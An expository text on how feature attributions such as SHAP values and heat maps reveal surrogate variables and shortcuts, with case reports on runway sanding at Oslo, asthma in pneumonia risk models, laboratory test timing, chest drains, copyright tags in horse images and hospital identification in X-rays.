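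The reply is right about the sand model, because +0.27 accurately describes how sand changes the forecast. It is also consistent with a warning from Dillon and colleagues, including SHAP's co-creator Scott Lundberg, that making a model's correlations visible does not make them causal effects. In their simulation of subscription renewals, SHAP did recover the true effect of one input, the state of the economy, which was largely independent of the other inputs and of any hidden cause. The data can help to check independence from the other inputs, but ruling out a hidden cause requires knowledge of the business.

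The reply does not rebut the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns the model's own behaviour. It is also a weak defence of conditional SHAP, whose scores reflect correlations in the data as well as the model. People also rarely want a description of a model for its own sake. A doctor who sees that a drug raises a patient's predicted risk will be tempted to stop the drug, whatever the documentation says about causality.

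### What an unexpected sign justifies

In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) show that one summary plot can have many explanations. They simulated hospital patients with suspected kidney disease and fitted a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.80. Insulin prescriptions had the strongest association with the disease, although they did not cause it, because the model had no record of diabetes. Older patients had lower predicted risks, although age raised the risk in the simulated population. Age and kidney disease both led to hospital admission, so studying only inpatients reversed the association. Smoking had the least influence, although it was a cause of the disease, because it acted through high blood pressure, which was also an input.

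Only the insulin score involves a surrogate variable. The age score would mislead anyone who applied the model to the general population, but it is accurate for similar inpatients. Carriero and colleagues caution that a surprising sign does not necessarily mean the model is performing badly.

Real models are harder to interpret because nobody knows the true causal diagram. In Chen and colleagues' model of five-year mortality, higher blood pressure and a larger waist lowered the predicted risk of death. Serious illness might be the hidden cause, since it can reduce both body weight and blood pressure. The pattern might also come from how the model divides its weight between correlated inputs, or from who took part in the survey, and the SHAP values are the same in each case.

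An analyst can conclude only that this model raises its forecast when the log records sand, given the attribution of +0.27 for sand. The idea that sand stands in for ice is a hypothesis based on knowing why crews spread sand. The analyst would also have to consider whether crews sometimes sand after a pilot complains, and whether the log leaves out days when the runway was closed.

Looking for scores with unexpected signs will also miss some surrogates. Dillon and colleagues point out that the positive score for advertising in their simulation looks plausible, so a company could easily have raised its advertising budget and discovered the mistake only when renewals failed to increase.

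## Case reports from operational and hospital records

Unlike the invented sand model, the real model at Oslo Airport had a record of ice. Midtfjord and colleagues still found that sand raised its forecasts of slipperiness. If sand is a surrogate there, it must stand in for something the ice record did not capture.

### The Oslo landings

The data cover 200,508 landings by Boeing 737s over the winters from 2009/2010 to 2018/2019. Flight recorders logged deceleration, brake pressure, engine thrust and other measurements for 60 seconds after each touchdown. The researchers used these measurements to calculate a friction coefficient, the braking force divided by the weight pressing on the runway.

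The coefficient measures the available grip only if the pilot brakes hard enough to use all of it. Midtfjord and colleagues called a landing "friction limited" if the pilot asked for more braking than the plane achieved for at least three consecutive seconds. They classed friction-limited landings with a coefficient of 0.15 or less as slippery, which gave 5,163 landings, or 2.6% of the total. They classed all others as non-slippery, including 193,056 in which the pilot never reached the limit of the grip. They accept that some of those runways were probably slippery too.

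The model had 151 inputs from two sources. Weather sensors measured temperature, humidity, precipitation, visibility and wind every minute, and the researchers added earlier readings, trends and running totals going back up to 24 hours. Airport staff wrote runway reports at least once a day and whenever conditions changed significantly. The reports recorded the type and depth of any contamination, such as slush or dry snow on ice, and whether crews had used sand or chemicals. Contamination type took up 30 yes/no columns, one for each combination of codes.

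Midtfjord and colleagues fitted the model with XGBoost, which builds decision trees so that each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree sorts the landings by a series of questions about the inputs. The forecast combines between 50 and 250 trees, too many for a person to read, so the researchers used SHAP. They chose the interventional version because they wanted to know how the model worked.

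The model's AUROC was 0.948. At the researchers' chosen threshold, it detected 92% of the slippery landings and correctly classified 85% of the others as not slippery. For the runway inspectors' assessments, these figures were 78% and 89%. Since slippery landings are rare, only 14% of the model's warnings were correct.

### What the summary plot showed

The published plot covers about 20,000 test landings and the 20 inputs with the largest total scores. The scores are in log-odds, so a score of +1 multiplies the odds of a slippery landing by about 2.7. That would raise a forecast from 2.6% to 6.7%.

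Much of the plot matches what engineers already knew. Contamination depth had the most influence, and deeper contamination raised the forecast, as did a cold runway, high humidity and heavy precipitation. Visibility also mattered, which is less obvious because how far pilots can see does not change the grip. Midtfjord and colleagues point out that poor visibility can indicate fog, which is common at Oslo Airport and can freeze on the runway as black ice.

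Damp and wet runways lowered the forecast. This makes sense because the comparison is with the average landing, and some landings were on snow. The researchers call these inputs surrogates too, because a runway recorded as wet usually has no snow or ice on it. Snow and ice were not hidden causes in the strict sense, since they had their own columns, but the model also used the "wet" column for some of the same information.

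One example is a forecast from the evening of 8 February 2018, when the runway had 8 mm of dry snow on ice. A second model, which predicted the friction coefficient itself, gave a value of 0.12. The explanation split the credit for one fact between two features, the presence of dry snow on ice and the absence of a wet runway. The interventional calculation creates unrealistic combinations of features, and can even place a runway in two mutually exclusive categories at once.

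The scores for wind showed a problem with the outcome measure. Wind doesn't change the grip between tyre and runway, but a tailwind makes the pilot brake harder, and steering in a crosswind uses some of the grip. More landings then reach the friction limit and can count as slippery. Midtfjord and colleagues conclude that the model predicts difficult landings more than slippery surfaces. In the second model, the effect of wind along the runway was reversed, and stronger wind went with more friction. The researchers think this comes from the way the aircraft performance model calculates the coefficient.

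### Two explanations for the sand

Besides the surrogate explanation for the sand score, Midtfjord and colleagues write that their results "might indicate that sanding is not always helpful". Earlier engineering work had found that sand can increase friction, particularly on solid contamination, but can make the highest friction levels difficult to reach.

The surrogate explanation is more convincing. Losing the highest levels of friction would turn an excellent surface into a good one, but "good" begins at a friction coefficient of 0.20, and a landing counted as slippery only at 0.15 or less. Sanding itself could explain the score only if it reduced friction more than the engineering work describes.

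The plot cannot decide between them, even though the model had ice among its inputs. To see why, suppose the invented airport from earlier hires an inspector to record ice. The inspector misses 40% of the icy landings, whether or not crews have sanded, and never reports ice that isn't there. The 10,000 landings now look like this:

| Runway record | Landings | Slippery landings | Share slippery |
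|---|---|---|---|
| Ice reported, sanded | 540 | 270 | 50% |
| Ice reported, unsanded | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| No ice reported, sanded | 810 | 189 | 23% |
| No ice reported, unsanded | 8,590 | 199 | 2.3% |

A model that fits these records perfectly lowers its forecast when a runway with reported ice has been sanded. When a runway without reported ice has been sanded, the model raises its forecast from 2.3% to 23%, because 360 of those 810 runways had ice that the crews dealt with and the inspector missed. The interventional SHAP value of sand is +0.18 for a sanded runway without reported ice and almost exactly zero for a sanded runway with reported ice. Every dot for a sanded runway would therefore lie at zero or to the right of it, although sand never makes a landing more slippery at this airport.

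A second airport could have the same table for a different reason. Its inspector would never miss ice, but loose sand on bare runways would itself make 23% of landings slippery. The fitted model and every SHAP value would be identical, yet crews at the first airport should keep sanding, while those at the second should stop sanding bare runways.

At Oslo, unlike in this example, the same reports recorded both sand and ice, so the sanding record was no more up to date than the ice record. It may still have reflected the crew's judgement of how slippery the surface was, or of how much of the runway was affected, for which the researchers had no stable data. One sand column may also have been easier for the fitting method to use than 30 columns for contamination.

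There is a third possibility, which the paper raises for wind but not for sand. Pilots receive the runway reports before they land. If a report of sand leads them to brake harder, more of those landings will reach the friction limit, even if the surface has the same grip.

### Removing the runway reports

Midtfjord and colleagues also refitted the model without any of the inputs from the runway reports. They wanted to know whether the system could run on sensors alone, so this was not designed as a test of sand. The loss of accuracy was tiny:

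| Measure | All inputs | Weather only |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.948 | 0.946 |
| Slippery landings caught | 91.8% | 91.6% |
| Other landings cleared | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| Average error in friction coefficient | 0.0254 | 0.0257 |

The drop in AUROC was smaller than the standard deviation of 0.005 across the ten groups of test landings. In the SHAP plots for the weather-only models, runway temperature and the accumulated amounts of dry snow, wet snow and rain had gained influence. The models could apparently still estimate what was on the runway from precipitation and surface temperature.

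The depth of contamination had been the most influential input in the original plot, yet the model could work without it. A large attribution shows that a model uses an input, but other inputs may be good substitutes for it.

This ablation provides less evidence about sand, because the researchers removed it only together with contamination type, depth and chemicals. Removing sand alone would probably have reduced accuracy even less, but that would not explain why sand raised the forecast. The full model still uses sand whenever the column is present, so its forecasts would change if the airport adopted a new sanding rule. A weather-only model would not respond to the column, which seems worth losing 0.002 of AUROC, although its training data also came from runways that crews had treated.

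The question matters in practice because Midtfjord and colleagues propose showing airport operators the SHAP values, on a screen listing up to five reasons for each forecast and up to five against it. They say this would help operators see which maintenance procedures would make the runway less slippery. But if sand appeared among the reasons for a slippery forecast, operators would naturally conclude that they should stop sanding. They warn elsewhere in the paper that the SHAP values explain how the models work, not how the inputs are related to slipperiness. That warning is right, and it rules out using the screen to plan maintenance. It also weakens their suggestion that the plot can add to the debate about whether sanding works.

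### Asthma and pneumonia

In the pneumonia case that Lasko and colleagues discuss, by contrast, the input was a real hazard, asthma, and the hidden cause was the intensive care that asthma prompted.

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a single weight.

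Another method in the project produced readable if-then rules, one of which was that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that this pattern was real in the data, because patients with asthma received such effective care that they died at a lower rate than the general population.

The project's members decided against using the neural networks on patients. They assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, which they knew several ways to fix, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but as a single visible weight that was easy to change.

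Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of model to one of the project's datasets. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died, and had 46 inputs, none of which recorded intensive care. The model was additive, which means that it forecasts the risk of death $p$ by adding up separate terms:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

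Each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how much one input contributes at each of its values. The last sum covers ten pairs of inputs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The model had an AUROC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843, and a doctor could look at every curve.

The first discovery of the asthma pattern came from a rule and the second from a curve, so neither involved SHAP. But the curves are closely related to SHAP values. In an additive model without the pairs, learning the value of input $j$ changes the forecast by the same amount whatever else is known. That amount is $f_j(x_j)$ minus its average, and Caruana and colleagues set the average of every curve to zero. The interventional SHAP value in log-odds is therefore exactly $f_j(x_j)$. A summary plot of such a model would also have shown asthma as protective.

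The curves also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. Researchers in the 1990s project had not noticed either pattern from the rules. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same explanation, that these patients get earlier and more aggressive care.

Another curve shows the effect of doctors' decisions to order a test for blood urea nitrogen, which rises with kidney damage, among other things. The database contained a zero when nobody had measured it or the value was assumed to be normal. The model gave patients with a zero a lower risk, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. Heart rate was coded in the same way, so 91% of patients had a value of zero, and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

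The treatment explanation rests on expert judgement, and the evidence for it is weaker than many retellings suggest. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the team took the asthma rule to its doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. They thought most of the asthma patients had probably gone straight into hospital, and some possibly to intensive care. They added that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Neither account reports a comparison of the care that the two groups received.

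The size of the model's error depends on how much each part of the explanation contributed to the lower risk of patients with asthma. If intensive care saved them, sending them home would be dangerous. If they survived partly because they arrived earlier in the illness, some of their lower risk would remain wherever doctors treated them, though this would not justify sending them home.

Caruana argues that the model would suit an insurer. In an invented example, 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die under the usual care, compared with 10% of the others. An insurer that sets aside money for the care of survivors needs these figures, and a model that ignored asthma would predict them less accurately. If the patients were sent home instead, 25% of those with asthma would die, compared with 12% of the others. A triage nurse needs this second pair of figures, in which patients with asthma are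 at higher risk. The hospital's records contain little information about that risk because so few patients with asthma were sent home.

Sha, Huangfu and colleagues (2026) used SHAP in *A machine learning-based predictive model for postoperative pulmonary complications in lung cancer*, a study of 1,097 surgical patients, 281 of whom had lung complications after the operation. One input was whether surgeons had removed lymph nodes, which they had done in 64% of the patients with complications and 43% of the rest. Sha and colleagues warn against interpreting this difference causally, because surgeons decide whether to remove lymph nodes partly according to how much disease they find.

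The paper concludes that the model identifies high-risk patients before surgery, but the model's inputs include lymph-node removal and the length of the operation, which is known only after surgery.

### When doctors order a test

The zero for blood urea nitrogen suggests that ordering a test can be informative by itself. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how well an order for each of 272 kinds of laboratory test predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. They used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals.

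For 233 of the 272 tests, simply having the test on record was associated with survival after adjusting for age, sex and race. Of these, 211 were associated with lower survival and 22 with higher survival. The 22 included cholesterol and prostate tests, which the hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

Both low and high white blood cell counts can indicate disease. Yet 85.4% of patients with a normal count at 4 a.m. survived, compared with 93.0% of those with a low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with a high count at 4 p.m. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night.

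The gap between tests was even more informative, because a doctor who repeats a blood test within a day is usually worried about the patient. When a normal count came less than a day after the previous one, 78.9% of patients survived. When the previous test was at least a year earlier, 97.4% survived after a low count and 95.3% after a high one.

Agniel and colleagues then compared models based on the timing of a test with models based on its result. Among the 174 tests for which either model improved on age, sex and race, timing predicted survival better for 118. This widely quoted result comes from patients who had the same test at least twice, so the models could use the time between tests. When the models could use only one test, timing and result did about equally well. The best single predictor was the result, or a flag marking it as abnormal, for 126 of 248 tests, and the hour or day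 of the week for 118.

The models were deliberately simple, so these figures do not estimate how much a full clinical model relies on timing. The time of a test, such as 4 a.m., would add less to a model that also included the patient's diagnoses. Some of the association may be biological, since certain laboratory values vary over the day. Early-morning tests are also more common among inpatients, but this explained only part of the effect.

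The meaning of 4 a.m. also depends on the hospital's routine. Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024) note in *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* that hospitals typically take blood for laboratory tests in the early morning, and that records document what happened and when, but not explicitly why. If a ward takes everyone's blood at 4 a.m., a test at that hour shows that the patient is in hospital but gives little indication of whether a doctor is worried. If a hospital moved its routine blood tests from 6 a.m. to 4 a.m., a model that had learned to treat 4 a.m. as a warning would predict higher risk for patients who were no sicker than before.

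A model can also learn something about a patient's health from the amount of data in the record alone. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Compared with patients in the healthiest class on the anaesthetists' scale, patients three classes sicker had about five times as many days with laboratory results and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders.

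### Forecasts that follow the doctor

If doctors' actions carry so much information, an accurate model might mostly be repeating what the doctors already suspect. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested how well a model could perform using such information. For 42.9 million hospital admissions, they gave the model basic facts about the patient and the admission, along with the first day's charges, such as those for an electrocardiogram, a blood culture or a dose of aspirin. The model received no test results, blood pressures or doctors' notes.

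They compared it with a published model that had used full medical records:

| Outcome | AUROC, first-day charges | AUROC, full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Given one patient who died and one who survived, the charges model ranks the pair wrongly 11% of the time, compared with 5% for the published full-records model. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe the charges model as only modestly worse, which is generous for deaths. But the charges model was also at a disadvantage. It sometimes had less than an hour of data, because the first day ended at midnight, while the full-records model had a full 24 hours and was tuned to two particular hospitals.

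The similar scores do not prove that the full-records model relied on doctors' actions, since two models can reach similar accuracy using different information. Some of the charges model's accuracy also came from age, type of admission and other facts that involve no clinical suspicion. The charges model is still a useful benchmark, because a model that does no better may add nothing to the doctor's own judgement.

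Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe how such a model could mislead a doctor. Suppose the doctor suspects a condition with a poor outlook and orders a test, and the result is normal. The doctor rules the condition out, but the model still predicts a high risk because the test was ordered. If the doctor treats that prediction as independent evidence and orders more tests, the model's later inputs will no longer resemble its training data.

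They also found that a model trained only on patients with heart attacks predicted those patients' outcomes better than a model trained on everyone. They suggest that the same clinical order can mean different things for different patients, so prediction is easier once a doctor has made the diagnosis.

Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) measured the contribution of testing patterns within a single study. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, they trained a neural network on 2.8 million laboratory values from 3,905 patients in Munich with ovarian cancer or multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The network predicted which of 162 complications doctors would newly record within two years.

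The researchers tried to keep doctors' suspicions out of the data. They used only 39 routine measurements and averaged repeated tests from the same day. They filled in every missing value so that the network's inputs would not show which tests doctors had ordered. The inputs still showed how many days had measurements and how far apart those days were.

A comparison model that received only the number of tests and the time they spanned had an average AUROC of 0.649, while the full network's was 0.734. The comparison model's improvement over chance (0.5) was therefore nearly two-thirds of the full network's. The laboratory values may contain much of the same information about how sick a patient is, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the network's accuracy came from testing patterns.

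Lübberstedt and colleagues also tested what the network itself used by shuffling the measurements, so that, for example, a sodium value might appear in the place for albumin. The amount and timing of testing stayed the same, but the AUROC fell to 0.57. If the network had relied mainly on how often patients were tested, the AUROC should have stayed closer to 0.649. The researchers conclude that the network's predictions depend on the identities and values of the measurements. The result is fairly good evidence for this but not conclusive, because shuffled values are unlike anything in the training data and could also have disrupted the network's use of testing patterns.

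Some tests may have been part of diagnosing the complication, so the researchers excluded complications that doctors recorded within 90 days of the last laboratory values. The AUROC hardly changed for deaths but fell by 0.062 for bacterial infections, partly because the exclusion removed patients with repeated infections.

### The cases that nobody reports

These reports show that models fitted to real records use sand, asthma and test orders in ways that would mislead someone deciding what to do. They also suggest what analysts can look for, such as a treatment that seems harmful, an illness that seems protective or a missing value that seems to indicate good health.

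These case reports do not show how often models rely on surrogates. Researchers wrote about sand and asthma because the signs contradicted what they already knew, and a surrogate with a plausible sign would have attracted no attention. Estimating how common the problem is would require choosing a set of models before looking at them and checking them all in the same way. The count by Agniel and colleagues comes closest, but it covers laboratory tests that predict survival, not clinical models that rely on those tests.

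Caruana says in his talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that his team finds problems of this kind every time it applies readable models to a new dataset. His extensive experience gives the claim weight, but he doesn't list the datasets or define what counts as a problem, and he was presenting the method used to find these problems.

The number of missed cases is even harder to estimate. The chest-pain pattern was already in the pneumonia data in the 1990s, but researchers on the project overlooked it because their rule-learning method never produced a rule about chest pain. The additive model revealed it about twenty years later. Nobody knows what else the original neural networks had learned, and there is no complete list of the surrogates in those records against which to check the networks.

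## Case reports from image models

The runway log at Oslo had a column for sand, so sand could receive a surprising score of its own. An image classifier receives only pixels, and nothing in the data labels some of them as a surgical drain or a copyright notice, so a person has to recognise the clue in the picture. The usual aid is a *heat map*, a feature attribution that scores each pixel or small patch and displays the scores as colours over the image.

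### How a heat map works

Most of the classifiers below are convolutional networks, which pass an image through many layers. Each layer responds to patterns in the output of the previous one. The last of these layers produces a stack of coarse grids, each showing how strongly one pattern is present in each part of the image. The network then combines the grids into a score for each class, such as "pneumonia".

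Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient method, starts from the score $z$ for one class. A gradient measures how much the score would change if a number inside the network rose slightly. Grad-CAM calculates this for every cell of every grid and averages the results within each grid, which gives each pattern $k$ a weight $\alpha_k$. It then multiplies each grid $A_k$ by its weight, adds the grids together, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the image. For grids of $H \times W$ cells,

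$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial z}{\partial A_k(u,v)}, \qquad L(u,v) = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(u,v)\Bigr).$$

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital*, apply Grad-CAM to a network that reduces a 320 by 320 pixel chest X-ray to grids of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell corresponds to a block 32 pixels wide, too coarse to separate a thin tube from the lung behind it. They also point out that in this kind of network the cells add up to the class score, apart from a constant, before Grad-CAM sets the negative ones to zero. The map therefore shows how the score is distributed over the image and is not an independent check on it.

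*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, begins with the whole class score at the output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit in the network divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to how much each contributed. If $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $R_j$ is the share that $j$ received, then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

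Suppose two-thirds of a score of 9 for "horse" came from unit A and one-third from unit B. A receives 6 and B receives 3. If A got five-sixths of its input from one pixel and the rest from a second, and B got all of its input from the second, the first pixel receives 5 and the second receives 4. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixel scores add up to the class score. Analysts use different versions of the rule for different kinds of layer, and some versions give blurrier maps than others.

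Gradients and LRP can highlight different parts of the same image. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares LRP with a plain gradient map on a network that plays Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The network had learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall. LRP gave high scores to the ball and the tunnel. The gradient map was brightest around the ball, where a change in position would have altered the network's output most, and did not highlight the tunnel.

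Neither method identifies which property of a region matters. If a heat map highlights a letter in the corner of an X-ray, the network could be responding to the letter's shape, its brightness or sharp edges of any kind. Some properties, such as contrast and sharpness, have no location. They depend on the X-ray machine and its settings, and Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) show in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that both can act as shortcuts for covid-19. A network that relied on sharpness could easily have a heat map centred on the lungs.

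### Ink and chest drains

Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before they remove it, so a photograph of the mole may also record the doctor's suspicion. Winkler and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2019. According to *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, a classifier rated several benign moles as more dangerous when there was ink next to them, which significantly lowered the share of benign moles it correctly cleared. Anyone can measure this effect from the change in the classifier's output, without a heat map.

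The same paper kept pictures with ink markings in its own data. Its task was to classify melanomas as invasive or not, and all of them needed surgery, so ink could not separate dangerous moles from harmless ones. The paper mentions a theoretical risk that doctors outline thicker melanomas more often.

Chest drains are a better-documented case. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the chest and collapses the lung, and the usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without a drain.

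The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax in the test set for a drain and found one in 80% of them. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Patients without a drain most need a diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless.

This discovery did not rely on heat maps. The figures alone do not prove that the network used the drain, since doctors may tend to drain larger pneumothoraces, which are easier to detect. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence. Its models were more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was visible, in men and women and in patients with and without the condition. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) repeated the original comparison on Stanford's CheXpert collection and found a smaller gap in AUROC (0.85 with drains and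 0.77 without).

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic search, grouping the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features and comparing error rates between the groups. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error group and 17% of those in the high-error group. The same search did not separate the known problem cases in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

Testing at another hospital might not expose this shortcut, because doctors there also drain collapsed lungs. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) warn in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that a model that exploits common medical practice may perform well at other hospitals and still have little clinical use. In an emergency department, it could miss collapsed lungs in patients who don't have a drain yet.

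### A copyright tag in the horse pictures

In the best-known case, heat maps revealed that a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network first trained on a much larger collection. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patterns in different parts of an image and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks the right images above the wrong ones. The deep network was much better on average, with a mean average precision of 72% against 60%, but for horses the two were almost level, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

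LRP showed that the two models reached these scores for very different reasons. It placed the deep network's relevance on the horse and rider, and most of the Fisher classifier's on a copyright tag in the lower left corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues then found similar tags in about 20% of the benchmark's horse pictures. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

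Tests on edited pictures confirmed the finding. The Fisher classifier no longer recognised a horse when the tag was removed from the picture, while the deep network's output barely changed. The Fisher classifier also labelled a sports car a horse when the tag was added to the car's picture.

The tag cannot explain all of the classifier's success, because about four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. Many of these came from riding competitions, where the classifier relied on hurdles and other surroundings. It recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane. Another classifier similarly used snow to tell wolves from huskies.

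### Sorting thousands of heat maps

Checking heat maps one at a time is slow, and an analyst who checks only a sample can miss a shortcut that affects few images. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heat maps so that an analyst needs to examine only a few groups.

The analyst first makes an LRP map for every image of a class and shrinks the maps to a common size. The next step is to measure how similar each pair of maps is. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives one formula for the similarity of maps $h_i$ and $h_j$:

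$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The similarity is 1 for identical maps and falls towards 0 as they become less alike, at a rate set by $\sigma$. Spectral clustering treats each similarity as the strength of a link between two maps and splits the maps into groups with only weak links between them. To choose the number of groups, the analyst uses eigenvalues calculated from the links. If the maps formed four completely separate groups, the first four eigenvalues would be zero and the fifth would not. Real groups overlap, so the analyst counts the eigenvalues before a large jump.

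SpRAy sorted the Fisher classifier's maps for horse pictures into four groups. One group's maps centred on the horse and rider, and another's on hurdles and similar objects. The other two groups' maps centred on the tag. Portrait and landscape pictures formed separate tag groups because SpRAy compares maps by position. A clue that appears in a different place in every picture might therefore not form a group.

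SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the deep network that had seemed sound on horses. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded other images by repeating their border pixels. In aeroplane images this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which supports the finding.

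A person still has to decide which groups are shortcuts, which is hard when people cannot see the clue. Networks can determine a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, although clinicians generally cannot. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares the heat maps of three models: the model under examination, one that predicts sex, and one trained for the original task on data balanced by sex. The method ranks the regions of the image by their scores in each model. If the first model's ranking resembles the sex model's more than the balanced model's ranking can explain, the first model may be using information about sex.

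*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison separately for each image and then groups the results, because an average over the dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. Both versions require the analyst to name the suspected attribute beforehand, so they are better for testing suspected shortcuts than for finding new ones. The evidence is also indirect, because two models can use the same region for different reasons.

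### Recognising the hospital

In the chest X-ray studies, researchers suspected shortcuts before they made any heat maps. Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai Hospital, and then tested them on X-rays from Indiana as well. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The network trained on both hospitals had these results:

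| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The higher figure in the paper's main comparison, the drop from 0.931 to 0.815, is the misleading one, because the network did no worse in Indiana than within either training hospital. When the test combines two hospitals with such different rates of pneumonia, a network can rank most pairs of patients correctly by giving everyone from Mount Sinai a higher score. A rule that did only this, without using the image, had an AUROC of 0.861.

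A network that relies on recognizing the hospital can also perform worse at other hospitals. Zech and colleagues trained networks on several samples of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the AUROC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When almost all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

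The heat maps came from a separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. The maps highlighted the corners of the image and the metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right. But covering the tokens would not hide the hospital's identity, because in a typical NIH image about 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. The maps show what information was available to the pneumonia network, but not which of it the network used.

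Training on images from a single hospital does not necessarily avoid the problem. Another network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards without error. The two used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a network could have used these differences to predict it.

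DeGrave, Janizek and Lee had a more specific reason to doubt the covid-19 models that other researchers published in 2020. In the worst cases, all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another, so a network could succeed by recognising only the source. The three researchers trained networks in the same way and tested them on new images. Their computer science department at the University of Washington reported that performance stayed high on images from the original sources but fell by half on images from other hospitals (Allen School, 2021). Networks trained on data from a single region, which should have been less prone to the problem, showed a similar drop.

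The researchers used heat maps only after the external test had made a shortcut likely. The maps helped to locate it by highlighting text markers, image corners and the diaphragm, sometimes along with the lungs. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes two checks on these maps. In the first, swapping the text between a positive and a negative X-ray showed that the networks' performance depended on it. In the second, the researchers used image-generating networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa, and the altered images usually fooled the covid-19 networks. Janizek adds that a network may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only when many are examined.

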